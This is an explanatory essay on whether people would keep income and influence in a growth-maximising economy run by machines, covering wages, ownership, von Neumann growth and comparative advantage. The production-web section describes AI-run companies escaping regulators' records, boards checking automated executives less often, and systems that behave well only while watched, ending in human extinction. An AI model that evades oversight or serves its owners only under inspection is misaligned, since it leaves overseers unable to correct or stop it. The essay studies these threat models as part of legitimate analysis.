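# Would an economy optimised for growth keep a place for people once machines do most production?

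## What it means for people to have a place in an economy run by machines

A machine economy is the part of an economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots produce, trade and reinvest with little or no human work. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to people if it came to cover most production. They disagree most about a growth-maximising machine economy, which reinvests its output in new capacity as fast as possible, either because somebody intends it or because faster growers drive out slower ones. Such an economy could be enormously rich, but people might not be able to live on their share of it.

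A person has a sustainable place in an economy run by machines if she has an income or a holding that covers her needs indefinitely at the prices of the time. "Indefinitely" excludes living off shrinking savings. A household that has $300,000 and spends $30,000 a year will run out in ten years if the money earns nothing, but can keep spending at that rate indefinitely if it earns 10 percent a year after inflation. "At the prices of the time" excludes an income that holds steady while the cost of living rises above it. A guaranteed $30,000 a year is not enough if food and rent come to $40,000. The definition does not require equality, so a family could meet it while owning a vanishingly small fraction of the world's wealth.

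### Wages, ownership and transfers

Most people's place in the economy depends on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, uses the example of buying a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas serve the customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work herself.

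Ownership can replace wages, since shares, land and businesses pay their owners whether or not the owners work. But many people own very little. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022, according to Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with Dwarkesh Patel. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which shelter them but give them no claim on what a robot factory earns.

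The remaining support is transfers such as pensions, benefits or a basic income, which last only as long as whoever holds political power keeps paying them. The economist Anton Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that a small share of fast-growing output would be enough to compensate workers for lost wages, though he expects the politics to be hard. Kulveit and colleagues are more doubtful about the politics. They argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented, and that workers whom machines can replace cannot gain leverage by threatening to strike. This argument about incentives is not yet a forecast, since governments today pay pensions to people who no longer work, partly because those people vote. Ownership also depends on politics, because a title to land is worth only what courts and police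 will enforce.

### The economics the argument needs

Most of the examples use a bakery. Its inputs to production are whatever it uses to make bread: flour, electricity, ovens, bakers and the site it stands on.

Ovens are a reproducible input. If they become scarce and expensive, factories invest in making more and the price comes down. The corner site by the station is a fixed resource, because nobody can make another one however much people will pay for it. Many inputs fall between the two. Korinek points out that expensive land led builders to put up skyscrapers, which get more use out of the same ground, and that new sources of energy may loosen today's limits on supply.

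The marginal product of an input is what one more unit of it adds to output while everything else stays the same. Suppose the bakery has two ovens. One baker makes 100 loaves a day, a second adds 80, and a third, who often has to wait for an oven, adds 60. If each loaf leaves $2 after flour and power, the third baker adds $120 a day. If all three earn $90, a rival bakery where another baker would add just as much can offer $95 and still gain. The bidding continues until the wage is close to $120, because a bakery that paid more would save money by letting the third baker go. The three are interchangeable, so they all earn about the same. Competition ties wages to the marginal product only loosely, since the owner of a town's only bakery can pay less, and unions or minimum wages can raise wages. The same reasoning applies to the rent on an oven.

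The labour share is the fraction of income that pays for human work. The three bakers together bring in $480 a day and take home $360, a labour share of 75 percent. Wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions. If better equipment raised the bakery's daily income to $4,800 and the wage bill to $480, each baker would earn a third more while the labour share fell to 10 percent. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a later essay by Trammell, illustrates the distinction with Italians, who earn a small share of the world's income but more than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

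A relative price is the price of one good in terms of another. If a television used to cost as much as a month's rent and now costs a quarter of that, a month's rent has risen from one television to four. Because one good can only become cheaper relative to another if the other becomes more expensive relative to it, Korinek rejects the hope, common in Silicon Valley, that advanced AI will make everything cheap. He thinks the relative prices of computers, robots and human work may fall while those of housing, energy and food rise.

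Subsistence is the set of goods a person needs to stay alive, or what those goods cost at current prices. Someone who needs $25 a day for food, a room and heating can live on a wage of $30. If rent and heating prices rise and she needs $35, her wage is below subsistence even though nobody has cut it.

### Why earlier machines raised wages

Korinek divides economic history by which input could be increased and which stayed scarce. He writes the pre-industrial economy as *Y* = *A F*(*T*, *L*), where *Y* is output, *A* is the state of technology, *F* is the rule that turns inputs into output, *T* is land and *L* is labour. Land was fixed and technology hardly changed, but the population grew. Each extra worker on the same land added less output than the one before, until the marginal product of labour fell to subsistence level and the population could no longer grow.

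In the industrial economy, *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L*), capital, *K* (machines, buildings and tools), multiplies. The number of people grows more slowly, so labour becomes the scarce input. Korinek says that output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution and that wages rose in parallel. The bakery shows why. With a third oven, the third baker no longer waits. If he now adds 70 loaves, the wage that competition supports rises from $120 to $140, though he is no more skilled. Trammell makes the same point with hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to swing them, while the hands become more valuable.

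Economists call inputs of this kind complements. As evidence that labour and capital have been complements, Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. He also notes that among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital. On this evidence, automation raised wages because every new machine still needed people somewhere alongside it. As long as that holds for some important goods, even very capable AI could increase demand for human work.

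Korinek's third formula removes the condition. He supposes that AI reaches human level at every cognitive task and that robots soon match people at physical work. Output is then *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* stands for computers and robots that can do whatever a person does. The plus sign means that adding a machine has the same effect as adding a worker. In the bakery, once a robot that does everything a baker does rents for $50 a day, the owner has no reason to pay a person more than that.

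Machines have the role here that a growing population had in the old farming economy. In that economy, wages could not stay below human subsistence for long, because people died. A machine's rent, however, can fall as low as the cost of building and running it, which may be less than a person needs to live.

Full replacement would remove the mechanism by which more machines have so far led to higher pay, but wages would not necessarily collapse. Much depends on whether machines match people at every task, how fast they multiply and what else becomes scarce. Some buyers will also still want human-intrinsic goods, such as live concerts, which they value because a person provides them.

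### How far machines are from doing most production

The main American surveys of AI use record whether a firm or a worker uses AI at all, which is far short of production without people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives results from its fortnightly business survey. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The AI Divide In Businesses* reports later results from the same survey, analysed by the office-space company WeWork. The figures for the two other surveys come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist.

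| Who answered | What they were asked | When | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Whether the business used AI in the past two weeks "in any business function" | Period ending 3 May 2026 | 19.8% of firms | U.S. Census Bureau |
| US firms | The same | July 2026 | 21.7% of firms | Poets&Quants for Undergrads |
| US individuals | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | November 2025 | 41% of the workforce | Allen |
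| US executives | Which of seven kinds of AI their firm uses, from robotics to text generation | November 2025 | 78%, weighted by employment | Allen |

The results range from a fifth to nearly four fifths mostly because they count different things. Firms with 250 or more employees use AI the most, and they make up 0.9 percent of American firms but 56.2 percent of employment, so weighting firms by employees gives a higher number than counting each firm equally. The wording of the question also affects the results. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question, reported use in manufacturing jumped by 159 percent, so the older and newer figures do not form one trend. Only about 20,000 of each 200,000 firms the Bureau contacts respond to its survey.

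AI use is also shallow. Only 12 percent of workers in Allen's figures had used generative AI at work every day of the previous week. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66 percent of American firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 did so solely to help people with their tasks. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it. Over the same months, a survey covered executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90 percent saw no effect of AI on employment in the preceding three years, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account of the working paper *Firm Data on AI*. But the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

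The labour share is a rougher measure, but it covers income and not just software. In preliminary figures published on 5 November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 percent of output in American nonfarm business for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau had earlier published figures just under 53 percent for the second quarter, but a September revision of the national accounts replaced them. Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* gives the share in early 2000 as 63.9 percent. The September revision went back only to 2021, so the two figures can still be compared. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American GDP as stable at around 60 percent for over a century, but they use a broader measure; nonfarm business accounts for about three quarters of GDP.

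A fall of nearly eleven percentage points is large, but most of the period came before generative AI. GDN Online, reporting the second-quarter figures, lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. So few firms are cutting jobs because of AI that the record low is poor evidence that machines are already replacing people. A labour share of 53 percent is also far above what full automation would bring, since the share heads towards zero in the standard models that Forethought reviews.

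These figures from 2025 and 2026 are a weak guide to the long-run outcome. Korinek expects a lag between when a machine can do a job at a competitive cost and when most employers use it, because firms have to build the machines, learn to trust them and sometimes wait for the law to change.

### Five ways to lose a place

Wages could fall below subsistence, which would hit people who own nothing hardest. The fraction of all wealth that people own, or the human share, could also shrink because machine-controlled holdings grow faster. This dilution can happen even while every person gets richer. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their comforts but lose their say over what the economy does. They reserve "absolute disempowerment" for when people struggle to meet basic needs, which they say could happen if, for example, machines outbid people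 for land, energy and raw materials.

A government, a company or the machines could also take people's property or stop the transfers they live on. And the machine economy could cause heat, pollution or other by-product harm that producers do not pay for, until the places where people live no longer support them.

People who escape one of these losses can still suffer the next. A shareholder who needs no wage may see her dividends grow every year but buy less and less land and energy. A farmer who owns his land outright pays no rent, but whoever controls the courts can take the land from him, and even a secure title will not help him if the air becomes too hot for crops.

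## Why an economy built for growth might stop serving people

An economy optimised for growth could be one that maximises gross domestic product (GDP), one whose companies maximise profit, or one that multiplies its productive capacity as fast as possible. Today GDP, profit and capacity usually rise together. In a machine economy, one could rise without the others, and capacity could multiply while people got less and less of what it produced.

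### GDP, profit and productive capacity

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Final goods include what households buy and the machines and buildings that companies buy for their own use. The flour a bakery buys is not counted separately, because the price of the bread includes it, but the bakery's new oven is counted. A robot that one automated company sells to another therefore adds to GDP, just as bread does.

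Suppose an economy produces $60 billion of bread and $40 billion of factory robots. Some years later, at the same prices, it produces $40 billion of bread and $160 billion of robots. GDP has doubled, but people have a third less to eat. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) argues that GDP could also keep rising through trade in online services without making people better off.

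Profit is what a company has left after paying its costs. A bakery owner who maximises profit may spend it all on a yacht, which leaves the bakery the same size, or open a second shop, which turns the profit into growth. Maximising profit doesn't determine who benefits from it. Today that is mostly shareholders, many of whom want to spend some of it.

Productive capacity is the stock of machines, factories and power stations that can produce more goods, including more machines. If companies make $10 billion less bread and $10 billion more robots, this year's GDP stays the same, but next year's capacity is larger. A growth-maximising economy expands capacity as fast as possible, which is a reason to avoid any human consumption that does not help production.

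### Why consumption slows growth

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow when it makes its goods mainly out of one another. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives a simple case in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel.

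Suppose a robot lasts one year and produces 13 tonnes of steel, and a new robot takes 10 tonnes to build. A hundred robots produce 1,300 tonnes, which is enough for 130 robots the next year. A hundred of these replace the worn-out ones and 30 are surplus. If all the steel goes into robots, capacity grows by 30 percent a year.

Now suppose people take a tenth of the surplus, or 30 tonnes of steel, to make bicycles. The other 1,270 tonnes build 127 robots, so capacity grows by 27 percent. The general rule is *g* = (1 − *c*) × *r*, where *g* is the growth rate of capacity, *c* is the share of the surplus that people consume and *r* is the fastest rate at which capacity could grow. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* follows work by the economist Michio Morishima to derive the same rule for an economy with many goods, where growth equals the rate of profit multiplied by the share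 of profits that owners save.

A gap of three percentage points in annual growth compounds. After 50 years, the economy that spared nothing has grown from 100 robots to about 50 million, while the one that made bicycles has about 15.5 million. The first is about 3.2 times larger, since (1.30 ÷ 1.27)^50 ≈ 3.2. The slower economy reaches 50 million less than five years later, but by then the faster one has grown further.

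The example exaggerates how much providing for people has to slow growth, because it gives them a fixed share of a growing surplus. In the fiftieth year they get about 122,000 times as many new bicycles as in the first. If they had kept taking the same 30 tonnes a year, the economy would have ended up with about 45 million robots, only a tenth fewer than if it had given them nothing.

Von Neumann's own model has no such consumption. People in it consume only what workers need to live, and von Neumann counts those necessities as inputs to production, like fuel. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) describes the model as making no distinction between producers and consumers. As long as the steel company needs miners, growing as fast as possible requires feeding them. Once robots replace the miners, feeding them uses up surplus that could have gone into building more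 robots.

Prices in such an economy measure this sacrifice. Balinski and Young (1974) showed in *Interpreting von Neumann Model Prices as Marginal Values* that, apart from some mathematical exceptions, a good's price is the rate at which growth falls as people consume more of it. If a bicycle costs ten times as much as a saucepan, one more bicycle slows growth ten times as much as one more saucepan.

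In his model, von Neumann assumed that natural inputs, including labour, could expand without limit, so land and sunlight never run short. He also assumed that people reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life. His mathematics shows what follows from full reinvestment but gives no reason to expect it, and most owners today would rather spend some of their profits.

### How competition might push people out

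Competition might lead to full reinvestment without anyone wanting it. Alexander illustrates this with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants something besides profit. The inventor believes that technology improves life, the workers have families to support, and the chief executive wants a yacht. The shareholders are saving for retirement, and the customer is a mother who drives her child to football.

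The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profit, so a company owned by ordinary, greedy shareholders could make all of them. Later an automated investment fund buys the company, whose batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If the same thing happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies that sell to one another. Alexander calls the result an "ascended economy". It builds mines, railways and factories and shows every sign of economic growth, but serves no human purpose.

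The profit motive explains why a company would replace its workers with cheaper robots, since the company keeps the savings. It explains less well how an automated fund would come to own the company. A company does not usually choose its owners, so someone has to sell the shares to the fund, and someone has to put money into it. Alexander raises this difficulty himself. Because people set up and financed the first companies, he expects the ultimate owners to be human, even after many layers of companies owning other companies.

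Pueyo tries to fill this gap with an argument from selection. Several schools of economics hold that companies tend to maximise their own growth, which is related to maximising profit but not the same. One explanation is that managers want to run something bigger. Pueyo puts more weight on a process like natural selection, in which companies that grow faster come to make up more of the economy whatever their managers want. Since growth depends heavily on the earnings that companies keep, he asks what reduces those earnings:

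Retained earnings = output − wages − payments to households − wear and tear − taxes

Suppose a company produces $100 million of output. It pays $40 million in wages, $10 million to households, mainly as dividends and interest, and $10 million in taxes. Replacing worn-out equipment costs another $15 million, which leaves $25 million for expansion. A rival with the same output has no employees and no human owners. Its robots wear out faster, so replacing them costs $25 million, but after paying the same taxes it still has $65 million for expansion.

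Pueyo argues that competition works against dividends as well as wages. He expects companies that pay profits to households to lose out to companies that have no effective owners or belong to other companies. He compares people who live on profits to parasites, which often die young and depend on hosts they do not control.

Pueyo's thought experiment assumes that technology has almost no limits and that governments do almost nothing to restrain markets. Under those assumptions, little could protect the dividend. In practice, start-ups need money and few investors will provide it without expecting a return, so companies without human owners may never become numerous enough to push the others out. Pueyo also leaves open whether an economy grows fastest when each company maximises its own growth. Two companies trying to grow might spend their earnings luring away each other's customers and add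 little to total capacity.

Alexander is not sure that his scenario is likely. He calls the post speculative at the start, and he thinks a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world from inside a laboratory before such an economy had time to form.

### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, sets out a more detailed version of the argument. Critch is an AI researcher who credits Alexander's ascended economy as an earlier form of the idea. He tells a story about what he calls the production web:

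1. Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes between staff.
2. Companies that use the software decide and negotiate faster. The others fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Together with robot manufacturers, they can keep going without supplies from anyone else.
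4. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the remaining staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods. Meanwhile the companies stop using banks run by people, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow the money.
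6. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Courts offer little help, because competition law asks whether consumers are worse off, and with goods so cheap it is hard to show that they are.
7. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with their own survival, they depend on the companies' well-defended facilities and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they eventually use up or destroy resources that people need to live.

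Most of these steps require no malice. A manager who buys the software may be trying to keep her company in business, and employees may be happy to retire early. The sixth and seventh steps need more explanation, because in them boards and governments lose control of companies they once had the legal power to stop.

Critch retells the story, varying which companies and systems take each step. In one version, software replaces engineers first, and the engineering software then produces automated managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries relax theirs or become unimportant. A much faster version starts with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency. Within about two years, their factories are building more factories across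 the Earth.

All the versions end badly, and Critch thinks this is because they all contain the same competitive pressure to produce. He compares them to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who walks in front, and if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. Likewise, if one company refuses to automate, its customers go to a rival that has automated, so stopping a single company or fixing a single AI system would not change the outcome. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

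The retellings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because governments fail to stop the companies in every version. Critch changes which jobs are automated first and how the banks respond, which shows that the outcome does not depend on who automates first. None of the versions tests what would happen if a few large governments decided to intervene.

A participant in the online discussion of the post argued that the United States, its allies and China, which account for a large part of the world economy, already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. The participant added that their leaders, if they had honest AI advisers, would know that they too were going to die, and would be few enough to strike a deal. Critch replied that he saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until it killed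 everyone.

By 2024 his estimates were much higher. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85 percent. He made this up from two parts:

| How humanity dies out | Critch's estimate | When he expects it to become unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities | 35% | Mostly before 2030 |
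| People survive that stage, but industries that do not need them gradually take over | 50% | Mostly between 2030 and 2040 |

The 50 percent falls entirely within the 65 percent of futures in which people survive the first danger, so Critch's estimates imply a chance of about 77 percent (50 ÷ 65) that the economy would then kill them. He divides industries into a machine economy, such as mining, construction and freight, and a human economy, such as healthcare, farming and education. He expects the machine economy to thrive while the human economy declines, which could lead to extinction through pollution, exhausted resources or war.

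These figures are one researcher's judgement, not the results of a model or survey. They rest on the argument from competition and also on Critch's expectation that between 1 and 10 percent of people will accept the replacement of humanity and gain power as it proceeds. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, of whom he thinks more than 1 percent, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel that way. That is alarming if true, but his colleagues are a poor sample of the people who control companies and governments, most of whom presumably want to live.

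### Would a loyal company turn against its owners?

The best-known objection to the production web comes from Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what the people they work for want. In the comments on the 2021 post, he pointed out that a company loyal to its shareholders can also automate fully, trade within the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against them.

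Christiano accepted that competition makes companies produce and save a great deal, but denied that it determines what happens to the proceeds. A loyal company could build as many factories as its rivals and still hand over the returns when its owners asked. If food or oxygen ran short, loyal machines would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. He also expected that an automated chief executive would warn its board if the company was heading for disaster.

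Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company, and faster rivals start winning its contracts. The directors tell the system to check in less often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will drift from their wishes, they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but they fail to agree, partly, Critch says, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

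Christiano thought this described an ordinary failure of alignment. A system is disloyal if it takes its owners' property and will not return it, or if it does good only while somebody is checking, whatever pressure led to its use. In his view, the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that the systems are disloyal, so researchers can help most by making them loyal.

Critch then illustrated the problem with two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group emerges that cares only about efficient business. It makes its country richer and stronger, and the other country copies it to keep up. The AI systems in this story obey their users, but more and more of the users do not care whether humanity survives.

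Christiano asked why that group would win. People who care about human welfare can invest too, and he thought spending part of their income on people would reduce their influence very little. Critch suggested that the efficient groups in different countries could easily cooperate because they all want the same simple thing. Christiano doubted this, since an American manufacturer that gave its best methods to a Chinese competitor would lose business and be driven out of the market. The two did not settle the question.

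Christiano's objection is strong against the claim that competition alone turns a loyal company against its owners. Critch never describes a fully loyal system doing so. His account depends on either systems becoming less loyal or owners caring little about other people. But competition could produce both, and then the outcome would depend heavily on how much work supervision takes. Most companies could manage a check that took a few people a couple of days. But if checking an automated company took months of expert work, a company that skipped it would have a real advantage, and its rivals would be under pressure to skip it too.

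Loyalty to shareholders would also leave many people unprotected. Another participant in the discussion noted that a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where some of its shareholders live. People without shares have even less claim on the company. More than four in ten Americans own no stocks, and a company could serve its owners perfectly while doing nothing for those Americans.

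### Who would buy the output?

Many people's first response to the idea of an economy without people is that companies need customers. Graeme made this objection in a comment on Alexander's post. He could imagine machines replacing managers and investors, but not seven billion consumers. Even if nearly everyone became economically useless, he wrote, a few million extremely rich people would still own the machines.

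The two companies that trade steel and robots show that sales can grow without human customers. Suppose steel costs $1,000 a tonne and a robot costs $10,000. The steel company sells its 1,300 tonnes for $1.3 million and spends the money on 130 robots. The robot company then spends all of that $1.3 million on steel. The next year both companies sell 30 percent more. Neither has any unsold stock, and no person has bought anything. If people receive little or no income, Pueyo expects companies to buy almost everything, in order to expand.

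A better version of the objection is that the companies might have no reason to keep buying. Today a steel company buys mining robots because it expects someone to want the steel, perhaps for cars that households will buy. If it expects households to stop buying cars, it cancels the order. The robot company then needs less steel, and both companies shrink. Companies that sell to each other in this way keep growing only if whoever controls them wants more capacity even if households buy nothing.

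Alexander doubts that people would create such a loop on purpose. The earliest companies sold to people, later ones sold to those companies, and each new layer exists to supply the one below it. A loop that served nobody would have to form by accident. He thinks accidents are possible, and mentions two pricing algorithms that pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. But those algorithms only raised a price, and a self-sustaining industry would be much harder to create by mistake. He takes gradual drift more seriously. If each of a hundred layers of companies slightly misjudges what the companies below it want, the last layer may be doing something that no person asked for.

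People could also sustain the loop. A billionaire who wanted an ever larger fortune, or a government that wanted enough factories to win a war, could keep ordering robots long after most households had stopped buying. So could management software that had learned to pursue expansion for its own sake.

Even if companies needed some human customers, they would not need everyone. Graeme's few million rich owners could buy enough houses, yachts and spaceships to give production a human purpose, even if no one else had an income. No single company can solve the loss of customers by paying people so that they can shop. A carmaker that gives its workers an extra $1 million gets back only what they spend on its cars, while its competitors get some of the rest.

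## Wages when machines can do every job

A person without shares or savings has little to sell except her work. Economists often argue that she can still find a job even if machines can do every job better, because of comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. Someone who is worse at everything can still make some good while giving up less of other goods than a machine would, though her pay might not cover her food.

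### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose a robot can bake 60 loaves or build 30 chairs in an hour, while a person can bake 10 loaves or build one chair. The robot is better at both. But the robot gives up half a chair for each loaf it bakes and the person gives up only a tenth of a chair, so the person has a comparative advantage in bread.

If she spends an hour baking, the robot can bake ten fewer loaves and use the ten minutes saved to build five chairs. There is as much bread as before, and five more chairs. If the robot's owner gives her three of them for her bread, she has two more than she could have built in the hour, and the owner keeps the other two.

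Comparative advantage guarantees that both can gain from trade, but it sets no minimum for what her hour is worth. The owner will not pay more for it than the cost of the ten minutes of robot time it saves. If a robot rents for $60 an hour, the most the owner will pay her is $10 an hour. If robots become so plentiful that the rent falls to $6, that maximum falls to $1, even though she bakes as well as ever and her comparative advantage is still in bread.

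Cheap robots also make bread and chairs cheaper, so the $1 might buy as many loaves as the $10 did. But robots cannot make some things cheap, such as the land that grows the wheat. If food, a room and heating still cost her $25 a day and she works eight hours, she can live on her wage only while a robot costs at least $18.75 an hour.

She also needs an oven and floor space. Suppose they together cost $12 an hour. The robot makes ten loaves with $10 of robot time and $2 of oven time, for a total of $12. She needs the oven for the whole hour to make the same ten loaves, which costs $12 before wages. At these prices her work is worth nothing to the bakery, and if robots become any cheaper, the owner will lose money even if she works for free.

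Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that most jobs use valuable materials or equipment, which employers will not want to hand to a worker who gets less out of them. He adds that an AI system may finish a task in less time than it takes to explain the task to a person, and that jobs may change too quickly for people to retrain.

A baker who owned an oven and a wheat field could go on baking ten loaves an hour for herself whatever robots cost. Trade could only improve on what she can make with her own resources, so a farmer is well protected, but somebody who owns nothing has little protection.

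### What happened to horses

Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something too. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, but by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. Cheaper feed did not prevent the decline. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that horses also needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and that both were more profitable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived.

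Automation that makes goods cheaper won't necessarily create enough new jobs for people, although it is often expected to because people spend the savings on other things. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that the same reasoning would have wrongly predicted that horses would keep enough work to cover the cost of their oats.

But people differ from horses in ways that affect their pay. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything horses did, which left horses nothing to specialise in. A farmhand could learn to drive a tractor, which made his work more valuable. And when mechanised farming made people richer, they spent little of the extra money on anything a horse could provide. Human workers benefited more when goods became cheaper, because American consumers, Albrecht notes,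 moved their spending towards services such as healthcare and restaurants, which pay a larger share of their income to workers than goods-producing industries do.

Unlike horses, people can also own property and vote. *Must-Read* (DeLong, 2015) quotes a passage in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee emphasise both differences. A horse could not buy shares in a tractor company or vote for a tax on tractors. These differences are strong reasons to think people could keep an income, but weaker reasons to think they could keep their wages, because dividends and benefits do not make anyone's work more valuable. To raise wages directly, voters would have to reserve some jobs for people, for example by requiring every hospital to employ human doctors. Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge that a minority has always owned most capital.

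### More workers on the same land

Matthew Barnett makes the case that wages could fall too low to live on in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Barnett defines as technology that can take a person's place in any task, including physical work. He describes the economy with a standard formula:

*Y* = *A L^a K^b W^c*

*Y* is output, *A* is technology, *L* is the combined labour of people and machines, *K* is capital and *W* is land. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c*, which are positive and add up to 1, set how strongly output responds to each input. If *a* is 0.5, doubling labour alone raises output by about 41 percent, because 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41. Doubling all three inputs doubles output, just as adding a second, identical Earth would.

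In a competitive market the wage equals labour's marginal product, which in this formula is *a* × *Y* ÷ *L*, a fixed fraction of output per worker. Barnett gives no values for the exponents, so take *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2 as an illustration. Suppose people earn $200 a day, and machines then increase the workforce 100-fold. If capital also grows 100-fold and the amount of land stays the same, output grows only about 40-fold, since 100^0.8 ≈ 40. The wage then falls to about 40 percent of its old level, or $80 a day, while the rent on an acre rises about 40-fold.

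| What changes | Output | Daily wage | Share of income paid for human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | $200 | 50% |
| Workers 100×, capital unchanged | 10× | $20 | 0.5% |
| Workers and capital 100× | 40× | $80 | 0.5% |
| Workers and capital 100×, technology 2.5× | 100× | $200 | 0.5% |
| Workers and capital 100×, technology 5× | 200× | $400 | 0.5% |

The labour share falls to 0.5 percent in every case because people now make up 1 percent of workers. But their wage can either double or fall to a tenth of its previous level.

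Barnett thinks something like the second row could happen soon after AGI arrives. Computer hardware can multiply much faster than railways or factories, so there might not be enough equipment for all the AI workers. As capital catches up, wages recover partly, but limited land keeps them below their starting level. How far below depends heavily on *c*. If *c* were 0.05, the same growth in workers and capital would lower wages only to about 79 percent of their starting level.

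A wage of $80 is still above subsistence for someone who needs $25 a day. With *c* at 0.2 and no improvement in technology, workers and capital would have to multiply about 33,000-fold to bring the wage down to $25. An economy growing by 30 percent a year, like the one that made steel and robots for itself, would grow that much in about 40 years. Technology would have to improve by about 5.4 percent a year to keep wages level over that time.

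AI may well speed up research enough to keep wages up for a while, and Barnett expects them to hold up or rise for many years. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. Growth of only 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows, more machines on the same land will push wages down. In the old farming economy, wages stopped falling at human subsistence, but AI workers need no food, so wages could go lower.

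Barnett estimates the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years (before 2045) and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are his own judgements, not results of the formula. The limit on technology also does little to support the earlier date, because a process that must stop within 30,000 years could easily continue through this century.

### Machines that are not copies of people

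Tabarrok objects to the way the formula adds machines to people. One machine can count as a fixed number of workers only if it replaces the same number of people in every job. An AI system that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks AI and people are much less alike than that.

Even human workers are not fully interchangeable. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for another. An elasticity of 2 means that when graduates' wages rise 1 percent relative to other workers' wages, employers reduce the ratio of graduates to other workers by about 2 percent. Tabarrok reports estimates of just under 2 for workers with more and less education, whereas perfect substitutes would have an infinite elasticity.

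If AI and people are imperfect substitutes, more AI lets each specialise, and a person adds more output than before. Tabarrok recognises that this may not raise her wage, because the price of what she makes could fall faster than her output rises. He therefore also relies on better technology, more capital and rich owners who spend their gains on things people can provide. He notes that wages have risen for two centuries even though the number of workers, who are close substitutes for one another, has grown enormously.

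That history is good evidence that more workers need not mean lower pay, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because the human population has never grown by 30 percent a year. Tabarrok also describes cases in which his argument would fail. Fairly expensive robots with human-like abilities might replace many workers without adding much to technology or income, or people might spend most of their lives and money in virtual worlds where AI makes everything they want.

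### What it costs to replace a worker

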